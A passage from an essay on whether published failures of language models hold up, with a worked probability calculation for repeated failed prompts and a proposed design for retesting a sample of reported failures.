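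Other factors raise the fraction that appears to hold up. A careful researcher who finds a working prompt before publication has no failure to report, so published failures have already survived some attempts to overturn them. Bowman notes that researchers are likely to repeat successes deliberately on each new generation of models, while "the opposite is true of failures". Many published failures are therefore never retested, and these look as if they held up.

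Some retests confirm the original failure. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) followed up a 2025 project in which a language model wrote autobiographical entries that did not match the record of the person's life. Two 2026 models given the same inputs also failed the fact check on every sampled day. But those inputs contained little about each day beyond a quotation, so the retest confirmed that the set-up fails without testing whether current models can write an accurate entry when they have the facts.

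A negative result that has held up so far could still be overturned next year, so a tally also has to include how hard people have tried to overturn each one.

### What five failed prompts show

The chance that a negative result is wrong depends heavily on how many different prompts the researchers tried. Suppose that, before testing, a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it. Each prompt has a 30% chance of revealing the ability if the model has it, and always fails otherwise.

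Out of 1,000 such cases, the model has the ability in 500. Five independent prompts would all miss it in 84 of those 500 (0.7^5, or 16.8%). They would also all fail in the 500 cases where the ability is absent. So when all five prompts fail, the ability is present in 84 of 584 cases, or 14%.

If the five prompts are near-copies, such as the same request with different punctuation, and all work or all fail together, they count as only one test. That test misses the ability in 350 of the 500 cases, so the chance that the model has the ability despite five failures is 350 out of 850, or about 41%.

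In general, if p is the starting probability that the ability is present and q is the chance that one prompt brings it out, the probability that it is present after n independent failures is

p(1 − q)^n / [p(1 − q)^n + (1 − p)].

| Independent failures | Chance that the ability is present (p = 50%, q = 30%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 9 | 4% |

Prompts can look different and still share a fault. Suppose half of the present abilities appear 60% of the time with each prompt, while the other half never appear because they need written steps and all five prompts allow only a bare answer. The average is still 30% per prompt, but five failures now leave a 34% chance that the ability is there, because repeating this kind of prompt can't detect the second half. Sato's five wordings for multiplication have this weakness, since they all asked for only the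 result.

The even odds and the 30% are assumptions, and changing them changes the answer. If each prompt had only a 10% chance of working, five independent failures would leave a 37% chance that the ability was present. The calculation is most useful for comparing studies. A negative result that survived a reworded question, solved examples, written steps and a check of the raw answers deserves much more trust than one that survived five similar wordings. Readers often can't make that comparison, since Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to the model tested.

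### How to make a proper count

A proper count would begin with a list of papers compiled without regard to which reported failures were later overturned. One possible source is *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which identified 14,648 papers from 2022 to early 2025 that discuss limitations of language models, and released a dataset of annotated abstracts. Many of these papers mention a limitation only in passing, so reviewers would first have to pick out the papers that report a failure from their own tests.

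The researchers would then draw a random sample of perhaps 200 reported failures, spread across years and subjects. If better prompting overturned 30% of them, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. Before any rerun, reviewers would write down each paper's claim, including which models it covers, and check the questions and reference answers for errors.

Each failure would need four tests, to separate the effect of prompting from that of newer models.

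| | Original prompt and marking | Best of a fixed set of alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Does the failure reproduce? | Does it disappear with the same weights? |
| Current model | Is a newer model enough? | Does the failure survive both changes? |

The alternatives should differ in kind, for instance by adding solved examples, allowing written steps, changing how the model gives its answer or providing a tool. Every failure should get the same number of attempts. Testers would choose the best alternative on one set of questions and score it on another. They would decide in advance what counts as overturning a failure, such as scoring clearly above chance and closing at least half the gap to human performance.

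Whoever marks the answers should not know which model or prompt produced them. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* had to discard its first set of ratings because the AI agent that rated the entries had also generated them and was not blind to their conditions. A second, blind set gave the same main conclusion but matched the first on only 74.4% of the labels.

The hardest part of retesting negative results may be obtaining the original models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) names 15 models, ten of which were no longer available by 17 August 2026 through the service it had used. Testers can run retired models on their own machines if the developers have published the weights, but not if the models were only ever offered through an online service.

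Failures that nobody can rerun should be counted separately, because treating them as confirmed would bias the result. If testers could rerun only 120 of 200 failures and overturned 30, the overturn rate among those rerun would be 25%. The rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 80 would have been overturned, to 55%, if all of them would have been.

The study should also rerun a matching sample of positive results to test Bowman's view that they are more reliable than negative ones. Positive results can fail too, as Vaugrante and colleagues found when they retested step-by-step prompting. Without this comparison, even a precise count of overturned negative results could not show whether such results are less reliable than positive ones.
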